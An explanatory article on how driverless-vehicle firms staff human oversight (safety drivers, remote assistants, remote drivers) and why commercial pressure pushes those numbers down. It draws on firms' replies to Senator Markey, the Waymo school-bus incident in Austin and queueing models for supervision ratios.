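# Human oversight staffing in autonomous systems and the commercial pressure to reduce it

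## The people who oversee a driverless vehicle

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that software drives while nobody sits in the driver's seat. Firms run them as taxis (robotaxis) and freight trucks. Every operator still relies on people to watch vehicles from a distance or from a seat inside, answer requests for help, talk to the police after a collision and tow away vehicles that will not move. These people are the oversight staff, which includes everyone a firm assigns to watch, assist, stop or recover an autonomous system while it operates. Their pay is a running cost, and the firms sell these services as working without people, so each operator has a commercial reason to employ fewer of them.

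Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a passenger when construction equipment blocks its lane. Road workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder, where vehicles may not normally drive. The software classes the situation as unusual and, before using the shoulder, sends camera and other sensor data to a remote assistant, a person who may be in another city. The assistant checks the images and confirms that the vehicle may follow the painted lines. The software then drives the vehicle around the equipment. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme attached to the standards body SAE International, uses this case in its guidance, and its director, Darcyne Foldenauer, explained it in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

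Other people could take part in the same ride. If the firm were still testing the vehicle, a safety driver would sit behind the wheel and could steer around the equipment without asking anyone. Some firms instead put a safety monitor in the passenger seat, who can stop the vehicle but cannot drive it normally. Had the robotaxi hit the equipment, an incident team would deal with the emergency services. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi firm Waymo, describes such a team, which has its own certification. If the vehicle could not move, a field crew would have to retrieve it. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares terms across countries, groups tow operators and roadside crews as "second responders". None of the legal frameworks in the glossary defines what authority these crews have over an automated vehicle, so they follow the operator's protocols.

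### What the software does by itself

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the reference text for most of this vocabulary. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes trip planning, so choosing a robotaxi's destination or deciding when it starts service does not count as driving it.

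SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, two of which matter for oversight. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, supervises the system and responds to whatever it misses. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures without relying on a person to intervene, but only within set operating conditions, such as a mapped district, daylight or dry weather.

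The levels describe what a maker designed the system to do, not how well it does it, and SAE notes that nobody can derive a system's level from observation alone. To an onlooker, a Level 4 prototype being tested with a safety driver may look identical to a Level 2 car with an ordinary driver, but only the Level 2 car is designed to depend on its driver.

When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, because a component has failed or because it is about to leave its operating conditions, the system must bring it to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The vehicle might pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, return to its depot, or stop in its lane. All of these can satisfy the definition, so a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still block a street until someone intervenes.

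### Two questions that separate the roles

Job titles are a poor guide to what these people can do, because firms and countries use "operator", "supervisor" and "monitor" for quite different work. A better way to sort the roles is by whether the person can prevent a crash in the next second and whether they act only when asked.

| Role | Can this person prevent a crash in the next second? | Does this person act only when asked? |
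|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Yes, by steering, braking or accelerating | No, the driver watches throughout |
| Safety monitor | Sometimes, by stopping the vehicle | No, the monitor watches throughout |
| Remote assistant | No | Yes |
| Remote driver | Only if already watching the road, over a fast and reliable link | It depends on the service |

The safety driver is the clearest case. AVSC (2019) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver", whose sole responsibility is to operate the vehicle safely while the software drives. The driver must therefore anticipate failures and control the vehicle if one occurs. AVSC recommends a second crew member in early testing to take notes and watch the system's status so that the driver can attend to the road. *Safety driver* (2023), published by the British national standards body, BSI, adds that the driver keeps the vehicle within its approved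 operating conditions and notices when it behaves in ways the developers did not expect.

The safety monitor has no comparable definition. The nearest match in *Automated Driving Roles* is the "safety operator", who may watch or intervene from a position other than the driver's seat. The controls within reach determine what a monitor can prevent. A stop button helps when a vehicle is rolling slowly towards a pedestrian, but it is of little use when the vehicle has halted on a level crossing or must swerve or speed up to avoid a truck drifting into its lane.

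In one of SAE International's examples, a driver uses a Level 2 parking feature from outside the car by holding down a button on the key fob, and releases it when a dog runs into the car's path. SAE counts this person as a remote driver because they are watching for hazards on the system's behalf, and would do so even if they were sitting in the back seat. By the same reasoning, a monitor's status depends on the software, not on where they sit. A monitor in the passenger seat performs part of the driving task if the system depends on their watching, and is otherwise closer to a passenger with a button.

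SAE defines remote assistance as "event-driven" information or advice that a person at a distance gives when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system keeps performing the complete driving task. In one SAE example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. AVSC (2023) describes the same arrangement as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle" and calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers".

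SAE distinguishes watching from being ready to respond, noting that a person who hears a fire alarm was not necessarily monitoring it. SAE draws this distinction for people inside cars, but it fits remote assistants well. They respond to alerts, and without one they may not know that anything is wrong.

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres in a second. If the connection takes 150 milliseconds in each direction, the car travels four metres before adding the remote worker's reaction time. An assistant who has just opened the request must also make sense of an unfamiliar street. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, includes answers from seven American firms. Those that disclosed their average one-way delay gave figures from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Several of the seven said that their vehicles often seek a minimal risk condition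 when they cannot reach a remote worker in time.

Remote driving is the direct control of steering, braking or acceleration from a distance. A remote driver could in principle prevent a crash, but some of this work takes place after the danger has passed. In SAE's example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down and parks itself, and a remote driver then steers it back to its yard. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff may drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for shuttles and delivery vehicles on fixed routes, also restricts remote driving to "very limited conditions". By contrast, in a service where people drive remotely all day at road speed, the remote driver does not wait for a request.

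### Watching from a distance

Remote monitoring is the hardest role to classify because published definitions differ on how much the monitor may do. The taxonomy used in the EUCAD Symposium's *Remote management operations* (2024) defines it as following a vehicle's state, continuously or at intervals, identifying problems and responding promptly. The glossary *Automated Driving Roles* describes a more passive monitor, who observes and raises the alarm but commands no manoeuvre. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles*, distinguish monitoring, assistance and driving, and add a fourth type, remote management.

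The British vocabulary followed SAE's definition of remote driving until BSI (2023) widened it to include watching the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under the wider definition, someone who watches a live video feed with a finger on a stop button is a remote driver, even if they never press it. BSI made the change after the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, had examined remote driving.

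A remote monitor who can stop the vehicle may be able to prevent a crash in the next second, and a firm may come to depend on this, but a monitor who can only report a problem cannot prevent such a crash, however attentive they are. Two services that both employ "remote monitors" can therefore face very different consequences if those monitors were absent. Both kinds of monitor watch without being asked, so they may notice a vehicle that is in trouble but has not requested help, which a remote assistant normally cannot do.

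### Preventing harm and getting vehicles moving

Oversight staff prevent harm and get stuck vehicles moving again. Safety drivers do both, often within the same minute. Remote assistants mainly help stuck vehicles, since a firm that can guide a vehicle past a blocked lane remotely does not have to pay someone to drive out to it.

The industry's account clearly separates the two jobs. Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and often writes about automated vehicle safety, told AutoVision News that the AVSC guidance makes the vehicle fully responsible for safe operation. On this view, frequent requests for help raise a firm's costs but don't endanger anyone. Koopman was worried about a vehicle that keeps driving without requesting help because it is "confused without realizing it".

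In a February letter to the firms, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) described remote assistants as a critical backup and argued that it can be hard to distinguish operating a vehicle from giving it specific directions. The firms replied that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office countered with a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency responsible for investigating transport accidents, in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus whose stop sign was out.

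One case cannot show how often bad advice gets through, but it does show that a system able to reject bad advice may still follow it. The vehicle sends a request because its software cannot interpret the scene with confidence. In SAE's example of the empty bag, the software had already failed to establish that the object was harmless, so the assistant's judgement is the best one available. If the assistant is wrong, the software may have little to check the advice against. Remote assistants cannot act fast enough to prevent an imminent crash, but their advice can contribute to one seconds later. In August, AVSC (2026) published guidance on training and human factors for remote assistants, which suggests the industry accepts that their performance needs attention.

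The distinction between the jobs still matters because removing staff affects each one differently. Without a safety driver, nobody in the vehicle can correct a bad manoeuvre. A remote assistant cannot do this either, so the software has to prevent the harm itself unless a monitor or a remote driver is watching. Staff in an office can quite easily take over the work of getting vehicles past blocked lanes. Without remote assistants, a vehicle that is driving well will continue to do so, but more vehicles will stop and stay stopped, and field crews will have to make more journeys. Some of the stopped vehicles will be in live traffic, where a service problem becomes a safety problem.

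### Where the work goes

When a firm removes a person, the question is whether the system can now do that person's work, someone else has taken it over, or nobody does it any more.

The answer can differ between tasks within a single job, such as the safety driver's. The software must take over braking for a child who runs into the road, and a firm needs evidence that the software is good enough. A remote assistant may take over steering around construction equipment, but will do it more slowly and with a narrower view. Either the software or a control room could recognise when rain has become too heavy for the vehicle's approved conditions. The least visible task is noticing odd behaviour that causes no crash, such as hard braking for a shadow. AVSC wants test crews to document such concerns. Without a crew, an engineer may find the event later in the vehicle's logs, a passenger may complain,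 or nobody may record it.

An empty driver's seat is consistent with all three outcomes. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know at least how often remote staff intervene and whether that rate rose or fell after the safety driver left. All seven firms refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their remote assistants intervene.

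## How different firms design oversight

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent seven firms 14 questions about their remote staff, and their replies contain far more detail than his office's report. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who advise the company's driverless trucks but cannot drive them. The other replies came from May Mobility, which runs automated vehicles for cities and transit agencies; Nuro, which supplies driving software to carmakers and ride-hailing companies; and four robotaxi firms, Motional, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

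Six of the seven signatories work in law, policy or government relations. The seventh, Ryan McNamara, heads operations at Waymo. The public has few ways to check what they wrote, although Waymo said that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the AVSC guidance.

In the table, "withheld" marks a detail that Senator Edward J. Markey requested but the firm did not supply. Some of the delays, and Motional's exception on licences, come from later correspondence that his office reported.

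| Firm | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Licence required | Shift length | Stated one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US licence and five years' driving history | 12 hours | Withheld |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's proposals | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
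| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Las Vegas | US licence, except for a few staff with a physical disability | Withheld | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States; cities withheld | US licence | Withheld | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US licence held for three years | 7.5 hours at the desk, plus breaks | Withheld |
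| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a US team may move a stopped vehicle at 2 mph | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Driver's licence; a Philippine one suffices for staff there | About 9 hours | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad; worst case withheld |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet; assess scenes and suggest paths on request | United States; cities withheld | Valid driver's licence | Withheld | 333 ms at worst |

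The delays cover only transmission. Markey had asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help, and how long it then takes to carry out an instruction. Waymo gave a median transmission time and said the whole exchange, from request to reply, takes "a matter of seconds". When a car is stopped and waiting for guidance, that total time matters more than the milliseconds spent on transmission.

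None of the seven firms disclosed how many vehicles each person serves, and only Waymo gave a staffing figure, about 70 people on duty at any time.

### Waiting for requests or watching the fleet

Waymo keeps its agents in a common pool. When a vehicle sends a request, software assigns it to a free agent certified for that type of task. The agent's next request may come from a vehicle in another city. In its reply to Markey, Waymo listed tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents don't watch cars that are driving well, so a small group can serve a large fleet. The drawback is that an agent hasn't seen what led up to a request and may have only seconds to work it out.

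Waymo sends emergencies to its Event Response Team, whose members are its most experienced assistants and all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, speak to passengers and police, arrange towing and gather the data that regulators require. Reserving these people for emergencies makes sense only if Waymo can tell in advance which requests are dangerous. An incident with a school bus in Austin later showed that a yes-or-no question can be as risky as a collision report.

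Tesla's operators also work from a queue. Software assigns each case to them, so they cannot connect to a vehicle whenever they like. Either the vehicle or a passenger can request help, so an operator may learn from a passenger about a problem that the software has not recognised, though not when the vehicle is empty.

Zoox told Markey that its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. It did not explain what tacticians should do if they notice a vehicle in trouble that has not sent a request.

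Zoox treats its staff as a limit on the size of the service. It tracks how busy the tacticians are in each centre, and if they are stretched it will transfer sessions elsewhere, bring in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Zoox loses fares when it withdraws robotaxis, so the policy is a real commitment if Zoox follows it. Zoox gave no threshold for withdrawing robotaxis and did not say how many times it had done so.

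Waymo forecasts requests for help by city, time of day and mileage, and staffs its centres to match. It told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile, that it expected this to continue, and that "our staffing levels will change accordingly". This is sensible if vehicles request help whenever they need it. But Koopman worried about the vehicle that doesn't detect its own confusion. It wouldn't request help, so it would lower the request rate, and therefore staffing, without being any safer.

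Only Motional gave a figure showing how the work has changed. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By 2026 the share was about 6 per cent, which Motional credited to better lane changes and avoidance. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. Motional also uses the path plans that its agents review as training data, aiming to need less help from them in future.

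### When advice is not enough

When advice can't get a vehicle out of a live lane, Tesla's operators can work through a series of stronger measures. They may nudge the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves. Tesla said in one answer that operators can take control at 2 miles per hour or less, and in another that the vehicle must be at a standstill. Tesla says the purpose of taking control is to move a badly placed vehicle promptly, without waiting for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

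Waymo rejects remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a vehicle stops partly in a lane of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at a fixed steering angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo said that nobody had used the tool outside training. Even if the software still carries out the movement, an agent who chooses when the vehicle moves and at what angle is doing something closer to Tesla's nudge than to answering a question.

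Aurora has ruled out remote driving. Interiano told Markey that its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder could drive one remotely. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This design removes one way to attack the trucks, but a truck that cannot move itself must wait for someone to reach it. Motional also forbids remote driving and sends field staff to vehicles that its agents cannot free.

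A firm that lets remote staff move vehicles needs a reliable link, strict speed limits and operators with driving skills. If it forbids this, it can manage with remote advisers but needs more field crews near its routes, unless its vehicles rarely get stuck.

### Staff abroad and long shifts

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and none of the other six firms uses overseas staff. Waymo hires them through vendors but supervises their work directly. The agents need a local driver's licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in the traffic rules of the places they serve.

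The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that distance slows communication with Waymo's overseas centres, that foreign law may govern them, and that their agents have not passed an American driving test. Waymo responded to the first objection by saying that the network route matters more than distance, because its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The office pointed out that the overseas delay was still two-thirds higher. Both are right, but the difference is a tenth of a second in an exchange that lasts several seconds, and the vehicle keeps driving itself throughout.

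The objection about licences is stronger. An agent who advises on a lane closure or a stopped bus needs to know the local law. Agents may learn it better from Waymo's training than from preparing for an ordinary driving test, but a licence shows that someone other than their employer has checked their knowledge.

Working hours also differ between firms. Aurora operates around the clock, and its specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's agents work 7 hours and 45 minutes, excluding lunch, and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both firms have procedures for people who report fatigue. Neither gave error rates by hour of shift, so it is hard to know whether Aurora's longer hours affect the advice its trucks receive.

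Firms also differ in what they measure. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, while Motional tracks successful sessions and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Speed matters when a vehicle is blocking traffic, but a speed target may encourage agents to answer before studying the scene. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which encourages agents to be careful, provided that someone notices the mistake.

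### A wrong answer in Austin

The firms say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice because the software runs its own checks. May Mobility said its software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo pointed to a video in which a vehicle held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The school bus case that Markey's office raised in reply tests those checks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating it. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo vehicle approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

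Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle set off past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The vehicle had stopped correctly before requesting help, and the agent's answer gave it a reason to go. The software might have moved off anyway, since Waymo says its vehicles resolve most requests before an agent replies. But the safeguard did not work here, and the type of advice helps explain why. In the video with the cyclist, the agent proposed a path, and the sensors could detect someone about to enter it. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact about the scene. The road ahead was probably clear, as it had been for the cars that had just gone by,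 so a collision check would have given the vehicle no reason to reject the answer. The firms' assurance is fairly convincing for obstacles the vehicle can detect, but much weaker for questions of fact like this one.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether the images had arrived late. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing did not cause this error. The NTSB has not reported whether delay contributed or what the agent could see. Its preliminary account, released on 3 March, gives no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

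Waymo vehicles had passed school buses before, for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Waymo blamed an August 2025 software release. Its vehicles are designed to avoid obstructing buses, but after the release the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

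In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the regulator also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. Remote agents may have contributed to several of them or only to the one in January. This matters for staffing because a software fault calls for an engineer, while wrong answers from remote agents call for better training, clearer images or a second opinion.

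### From a safety driver to public rides

A safety driver in the Austin vehicle could have kept it stopped regardless of the agent's answer. Firms usually give up that protection in stages. They test with a safety driver, then send the vehicle out empty, then carry employees, and finally open the service to the public. An empty test car puts other road users at risk but no passengers. Employee rides add boarding and drop-offs, with passengers who know they are taking part in a test.

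Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid are partway through this process in the San Francisco Bay Area. They plan a robotaxi service using Lucid's vehicles, Nuro's software and Uber's app. Nuro began road tests with a safety driver in December 2025, and selected Uber employees began booking rides in April 2026. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reported that these rides would test pick-ups and drop-offs in particular. The cars still had safety drivers, so employees were riding before the empty-car stage had begun. The order of the stages depends on separate decisions about when to remove the safety driver and when to admit passengers.

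In May, California gave Nuro a permit to test without a safety driver in two counties, by day or night, at up to 45 miles per hour, according to Electrek. EVMagz noted that Nuro still could not carry passengers without a safety driver or charge fares. The partners announced their first driverless tests about six months later, on 24 November, initially in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale.

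GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reported that employees will be the first to ride without a safety driver and that the partners expect to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027. In May, Electrek expected the service to open before the end of 2026. Even the later date leaves little more than four months for the empty-car tests, the employee rides and any further permits. Uber has agreed to buy at least 35,000 of the vehicles, a large commitment that depends on the result.

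The partnership also divides the oversight work. Nuro's remote assistants are all in the United States, and the company told Markey that it adds those based in California to its state permits. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reported that Uber will provide support for the service, and dpa-AFX's *Uber, Lucid, Nuro Begin Robotaxi Testing In San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Uber and its fleet partners will own and operate the vehicles. A robotaxi stuck in traffic could therefore need help from more than one company's staff, and counting only Nuro's assistants would miss some of the people involved.

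A firm's stage of deployment also affects how much its remote staff matter. Markey's office noted that Motional typically operated with a person in the vehicle, which may make a slow connection more acceptable. Without that person, a delay or wrong answer from remote staff has more serious consequences.

### Why firms withhold the rate of help

Markey asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of those sessions in which a person changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven firms withheld both figures. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Nuro argued that disclosing specific details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or expose proprietary information, and Tesla cited trade secrets.

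Waymo gave the fullest reasons for withholding the number of requests. It argued that the raw number is not material to how well its system performs, because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It also called the figures trade secrets that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and expansion plans, and it was unwilling to put them in a letter that Markey might publish without legal protection for confidential data.

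The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey countered that frequent help would undermine the firms' claims of autonomy, and that firms making bold statements about safety owe it to the public to disclose how often their vehicles need help. It found Tesla's refusal to do so especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive the vehicles.

Waymo is right that a raw count of requests would mislead. A vehicle that requests confirmation and then proceeds by itself has not relied on anyone, and a cautious system might send more requests than a reckless one. But Waymo also withheld the other figure Markey asked for, how often human input changes the vehicle's plan, which would separate the requests that mattered from those that did not.

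The commercial argument is stronger, because a rival could learn a good deal from a request rate broken down by city and month. That is a reason to give the figures to a regulator in confidence or to publish them as broad averages. Waymo said it remained willing to engage with Markey's office. May Mobility said that firms have no standard way to count sessions, so their numbers would not be comparable. A shared definition would solve this, and AVSC already writes definitions for the firms.

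Markey had also asked about every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional stated that it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets and national security. Its letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after its agent in Michigan answered "No" and two weeks before the NTSB made that answer public.

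## How many vehicles one remote worker can serve

The firms that would not tell Markey how often their vehicles need help also withheld their supervision ratios, meaning the number of vehicles in service per remote worker on duty at the same time. Analysts follow this ratio because a higher one spreads each salary over more miles and seems to show that the software is improving. Better software raises the ratio, but so do a larger fleet, slower responses from remote workers and a more generous way of counting.

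### What the ratio counts

Two counts of the staff at Cruise, a robotaxi firm that General Motors owned, differ by a factor of more than 20. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle. A Cruise spokesperson told CNBC that the firm had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, believed that the newspaper had included the people who clean, charge and maintain the vehicles, which is a likely reason for the difference. He said this in a post on the forum Hacker News, which a reader copied into the comments under Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

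Estimating what a robotaxi costs to run requires the larger staff count, which includes cleaners, but the number of assistants is enough to judge whether a stuck vehicle will get a quick answer.

Vogt also disputed the newspaper's claim that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. He said this was how often vehicles opened remote sessions, and that they did so before they were certain to need help, so many sessions ended before a person had looked at anything. Cruise put the interval at four to five miles and said its assistants answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quoted the firm's estimate that sessions took up 2 to 4 per cent of a vehicle's time on the road. That is the most useful figure Cruise released, because it combines how often vehicles need help with how long the help takes.

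Waymo has not published a ratio of vehicles to agents, but in February 2026 it reported a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though the ratio changes considerably depending on which vehicles and staff are counted.

| What the count includes | Calculation | Vehicles per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, agents on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
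| Vehicles driving in an average hour, agents on duty | 1,600 ÷ 70 | 23 |
| Whole fleet, all agents employed | 3,000 ÷ 350 | 9 |

The second and third rows rest on assumptions. Waymo's vehicles cover more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 of them are driving at any moment, while the rest are charging, parked or in a workshop. The third row assumes five employees for each post, since a week has 168 hours and agents need leave and training. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but 70 is the number of posts, about a fifth of the workforce estimated here.

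The middle row is closest to the definition of the supervision ratio. It is also the fairest comparison with Cruise, whose figure covered driverless vehicles on the road. Waymo's headline ratio of 43 is more than double Cruise's 15 to 20, but a different guess about average speed could close the gap between the middle row's 23 and Cruise's range.

Chinese firms report to investors how many vehicles each remote operator serves. According to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics trade paper, WeRide said on an earnings call that it had 40 vehicles per operator overall in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. The article, which relied on the newsletter AV Market Strategist, also gave figures of 20 for Pony.ai and three for WeRide in Saudi Arabia.

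These numbers are second-hand, and the article did not explain whether they cover all vehicles owned or only those in service. The newsletter divided the size of Waymo's fleet by its number of agents on duty to get 43 vehicles per agent, and the article concluded that WeRide had reached Waymo's level. WeRide is well ahead of Waymo on this measure if it counts only vehicles in service, and about level if it counts every vehicle it owns.

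### Staffing as a queue

A remote assistance centre has the same staffing problem as a telephone call centre. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, each one occupies an agent, and a request has to wait if every agent is busy. The workload is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time. If 96 requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, an average of 48 agents are busy.

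A centre with exactly 48 agents would fail, because a backlog would form whenever requests arrived a little faster than usual, and the agents would have no spare time to clear it. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), which models doctors answering patients online, sets the minimum at the first whole number above the workload, which here is 49. Even 49 agents would be far too few for quick answers. In the same model, the chance of a wait rises steeply as the doctors get close to being busy all the time, and near that point a slight slowdown in their work lengthens waits disproportionately.

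The centre therefore needs spare agents, and a standard rule gives the number. If vehicles run into trouble independently of one another, the number of requests in progress varies around its average by roughly the square root of that average. A manager covers these random peaks by adding a multiple of the square root:

agents on duty = workload + β × √workload

The multiplier β sets the quality of service. With β at 2 and the half-minute sessions assumed here, fewer than 4 per cent of requests have to wait, and most of those wait only a few seconds. This is close to the standard Cruise claimed.

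The table applies the rule to a small and a large fleet, using assumed values for all inputs. The 3 per cent is the middle of Cruise's range for the share of time a vehicle spends in a remote session, and the larger fleet size matches the estimated number of Waymo vehicles driving in an average hour.

| | 100 vehicles | 1,600 vehicles | 1,600 vehicles with better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time each vehicle needs an agent | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
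| Agents busy on average | 3 | 48 | 24 |
| Spare agents (2 × √workload) | 3.5 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Agents on duty, rounded up | 7 | 62 | 34 |
| Vehicles per agent | 14 | 26 | 47 |

The ratio nearly doubles between the first two columns, although the software is the same and each vehicle needs just as much help. The fleet is 16 times larger, but its random peaks in demand are only four times larger, so the bigger centre needs fewer spare workers per vehicle. Vogt said Cruise was deliberately overstaffed for its small fleet, to handle local bursts of demand, and that a larger fleet would need fewer assistants per vehicle.

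Fleet growth can raise the ratio only up to a limit. If each vehicle needs an agent 3 per cent of the time, an agent who never paused could serve at most 33 vehicles. Only less frequent or shorter sessions can raise that limit. If WeRide's figure of 40 counts vehicles on the road and the operators are keeping up, its vehicles need help less than 2.5 per cent of the time. That would be good evidence about the software. The rise from 10 to 40 is weaker evidence, because part of it may come from a larger fleet sharing the same operators, so Elektroniktidningen was only partly right to call the ratio a measure of the technology's maturity.

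The low Saudi figure may have a similar explanation. By the same rule, a separate team serving ten vehicles would need two people, or one for every five vehicles, even if it used the same software as the big fleet. WeRide may also want closer supervision in a new market, or local rules may require it.

Waymo has about 70 agents, surprisingly close to the middle column's figure of 62 for 1,600 moving vehicles that need as much help as Cruise's did in 2023. Waymo's vehicles may need less help than that, since some of the 70 belong to the Event Response Team, others check whether cabins are clean, and the firm may keep more spare staff than the rule suggests. But a ratio of 43 vehicles per agent doesn't prove that they need much less. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen, but it withheld the request rate, which would settle the question.

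Sharing a remote worker among vehicles works less well when the worker does the driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated trucks that people drive from a distance. An operator can serve several trucks only by switching to another when one is idle. If trucks moved for 60 per cent of the working day, an operator could serve at most 1.7 trucks on average. The best ratio in the simulation depended on fleet size, operating hours and the required level of service. Trips also bunched at certain hours, so a daily average would understate the staff needed at the peak.

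Some requests cannot wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers remote supervisors who take charge of automated vehicles as they merge from on-ramps. A vehicle merges unsupervised if every supervisor is busy, so the paper looks for the smallest team that keeps the share of such merges below a chosen level of risk. With a workload of three merges at a time, seven supervisors would miss about 2.2 per cent and eight about 0.8 per cent. Each miss is a safety failure if a firm relies on remote staff to prevent crashes, but means a longer stop if the firm uses them only to free stuck vehicles.

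### When requests arrive together

The square-root rule assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently of one another. This is reasonable for double-parked vans and odd-looking bags, but not for a storm, a stadium emptying after a match or a faulty software release, because these give many vehicles the same problem at once.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) took a driverless taxi fleet as its example and estimated how many remote operators the fleet would need as it grew. It used New York taxi data and the reports Cruise filed in California in 2018 on how often its software disengaged. It repeated the estimate for requests arriving in groups, with relative sizes of 100, 250 and 500. Even then, the paper found that remote centres could be very efficient compared with having one person per vehicle.

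However, a large fleet loses much of its advantage when requests arrive in groups. Suppose the 1,600 vehicles send the same 96 requests a minute, but in groups of 100 that arrive about once a minute. The workload is still 48, but the peaks are about seven times larger. The centre would need roughly 147 agents instead of 62, and the ratio would fall from 26 vehicles per agent to 11, which is lower than the ratio for the 100-vehicle fleet whose requests arrive separately.

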